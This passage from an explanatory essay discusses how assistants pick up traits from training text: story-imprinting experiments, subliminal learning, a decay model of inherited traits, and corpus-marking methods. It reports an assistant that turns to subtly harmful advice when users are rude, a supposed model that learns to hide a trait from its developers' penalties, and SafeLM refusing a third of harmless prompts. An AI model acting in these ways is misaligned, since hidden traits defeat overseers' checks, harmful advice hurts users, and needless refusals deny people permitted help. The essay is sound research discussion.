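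Another limitation is that the dilemma scores can reflect a small shift in preference that doesn't change what a user would read. The team measured how much probability a model gave to each option, because models often hedged or refused when they could write freely.

### Traits from characters who are not AIs

The reflections in that experiment had a label that tied them to the assistant. Most human writing has no such label, so it matters whether an assistant also picks up traits from people in ordinary text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning finished assistants on short synthetic stories about humans.

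In their first experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. Another model then played the user in 1,440 conversations with the assistant, turning rude in 720 and staying polite in the other 720. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of the rude conversations and none of the polite ones. When the training set contained none of the stories with harmful advice, the rate for rude users was 0.9 percent.

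Traits could pass to the assistant even when no character said them aloud. In another set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration suggests enjoyment or reluctance through body language. Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then had to choose between tasks:

| Stories in fine-tuning | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films or books |
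|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral helper | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No story mentioned logic puzzles, so the model had learned something broader than a preference for one program. Fine-tuning on the neutral stories also moved the first figure by 7 points, so some of the change came from fine-tuning on stories, regardless of their content.

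The assistant picked up habits from some characters more than others. The researchers mixed two kinds of stories. In one, helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other, dismissive people talk about crows instead. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits and used the one that matched the kind of character it was playing.

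The similarity can be subtle. In two otherwise identical sets of stories, the helpers in one set owned mugs or clothes from elite universities, such as Yale, while those in the other owned items from less prestigious ones. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite group's habit 49.6 percent of the time and the other group's 21.7 percent. In a related test, it moved towards the moral position the elite characters defended.

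These results suggest another way data selection could shape an assistant. A quality filter that favours polite, educated explainers also increases the share of text from writers who resemble an assistant. Any other views or habits those writers share may transfer to the assistant more readily than their frequency in the corpus would suggest. The GPT-3-style filter favours school newspapers from wealthier areas, so the writers it selects could realistically share such traits. Nobody has yet measured whether a filter affects a finished assistant in this way.

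*Story Imprinting* also complicates the persona selection model. A story about two humans is not direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and talking about bees after a prohibition is probably not a trait of any character in the pretraining text. The paper suggests instead that when a chat puts the network in an internal state similar to the one it was in at that point in the stories, it continues in the same way. The two accounts are still similar, because this one also relies on overlap between how the network represents people and how it represents the assistant.

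One result from pretraining seems to conflict with this one. In a test with smaller models, Minder and colleagues found that third-person reflections barely improved constitution-following, while third-person stories clearly changed the assistants in *Story Imprinting*. The reflections commented on documents, whereas the stories showed a helper handling someone's request, which is much closer to a chat. Training on the stories also came last, after post-training had created the assistant.

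Because of that order, the main experiments never put the altered models through post-training, so they show how traits can reach an assistant but not whether traits from pretraining last. A similar effect appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base when example dialogues were used to bring out a helpful or dismissive persona, but mixing the stories with text resembling a pretraining corpus weakened it substantially. Simple triggered habits, however, survived mixing with ordinary chat data.

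In all of these stories, a careful reader could notice the trait. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) studied subliminal learning, in which language models pass on traits through hidden signals in data. Where that happens, a developer could not find the trait by reading the training text, and a filter based on the text's meaning would miss it.

### Inheritance without a decision

Chatbot text is well suited to passing on such traits because its speaker resembles the next assistant more than almost anyone else in the corpus does. Janus, in a reply to nostalgebraist, argued that earlier chatbots influence later ones more than any particular discussion of AI does. Marks and colleagues likewise expect that text about earlier systems may gradually form a concept of an AI assistant that later systems use. Both processes can happen without a developer deciding that the next model should resemble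 the last one.

How long an inherited trait lasts depends on two quantities. Let $e_t$ be how much more common the trait is in generation $t$'s answers than in human text. If chatbots write a share $m$ of the next corpus, and a fraction $\rho$ of the base model's lean survives post-training, then without any selection

$$e_{t+1} = m\,\rho\,e_t$$

If $m$ is 50 percent and $\rho$ is 80 percent, an excess of 20 percentage points falls to 8 in the next generation and about 3 in the one after. At the much lower shares likely in a corpus built from old crawls, the excess would nearly vanish in one generation. A trait passed on by inertia therefore fades unless people or filters also prefer it.

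This calculation assumes that the model blends all its sources. But a good predictor can often distinguish a chatbot's text from a person's, and after a chat prompt it continues the chatbot's. Human text then dilutes the trait much less, so the factor is closer to $\rho$ than to $m\rho$, and an excess of 20 points would still be about 13 after two generations.

Developers can usually override a behaviour once they have described it and can measure it. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, a modest number of safety examples restored refusals regardless of the pretraining text. Developers can also penalise em dashes if they dislike them. Traits that nobody tests for, such as a preference for analytical tasks or a habit of ranking creativity above truthfulness, are the most likely to be inherited.

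Janus warns that penalties can also backfire. If base models tended to imitate Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, developers might penalise any mention of it. A model could learn to hide the resemblance rather than lose it, and its successors could learn from its evasions. Janus would prefer a model that can acknowledge the influence and say how it differs from Sydney. This is a thought experiment, but it raises a practical difficulty, because a trait that appears less often may still be there.

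### Choosing the target openly

Since some selection is unavoidable, developers could at least state what they want the predictor to learn and build the corpus so that outsiders can check it. Several of the methods described above could help, though they have different drawbacks.

A developer could put a marker before each chatbot-written document, so that the network learns the chatbot's habits under that marker and human habits elsewhere. The network could still learn the information in those documents, and the marker would let people ask for either kind of writing. Developers can easily mark text they generate themselves, because they know where it came from.

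Tagging web pages as model-written depends on imperfect detectors. Suppose that models wrote 33 percent of a set of English pages, and that a detector catches 72 percent of those and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human pages, roughly the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for one detector. About 13 percent of the untagged pages would still be model-written, and about 11 percent of the tagged ones would be human. The network would learn a less clear distinction between human and model text, and many of the wrongly tagged pages would probably be formal human writing.

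Markers can also record a judgement of the text instead of its author. This method, called conditional training, did best overall in the 2023 comparison with filtering. However, developers have to define the property in advance and score the whole corpus, and the scorer's hidden preferences affect the markers. The model also still learns the unwanted text, so the method is a poor choice for keeping knowledge out of a model.

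Combining markers with other safety data can also make a model too cautious. SafeLM is a family of models whose developers marked harmful text, rewrote some of it and added examples of refusals. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts. Their own post-training reduced this to 17.3 percent, but more jailbreaks then succeeded. Because SafeLM combines several measures, these figures don't isolate the effect of the markers.

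A developer could exclude nearly all chatbot writing, without needing a detector, by training only on text from before November 2022. Most of the snapshots behind Olmo 3 are older than that, so plenty of text would remain, but the base model would learn nothing about later events, software or science. An earlier cut-off would leave far less text. The pre-1931 corpus used for talkie is about 4 percent of the size of Olmo 3's main mix.

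A date limit also has to cover everything added by hand, because model-written exercises in midtraining would bring back the chatbot's habits. Post-training can bring them back too, as happened with talkie. Old text isn't a neutral target either, since it reflects the preferences of the people who wrote, published and preserved it.

**Explicit personas.** Writing a character into the corpus, as Minder and colleagues did, is the most direct method, since anyone can read the constitution and test the model against it. It also requires the most work. Someone has to choose the values, and another model had to write 51.4 million reflections, which brought its habits of expression into the corpus along with the intended values. The larger models with reflections in midtraining lost a little general capability, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the character took up room that facts would otherwise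 have used.

The method also requires control over post-training, because the chosen values hardly affected the model's answers to the dilemmas when it replied in another voice. This is a particular problem for developers who release a base model's weights. They can publish the character they put into the corpus, but whoever fine-tunes the model next may give the assistant a different one.
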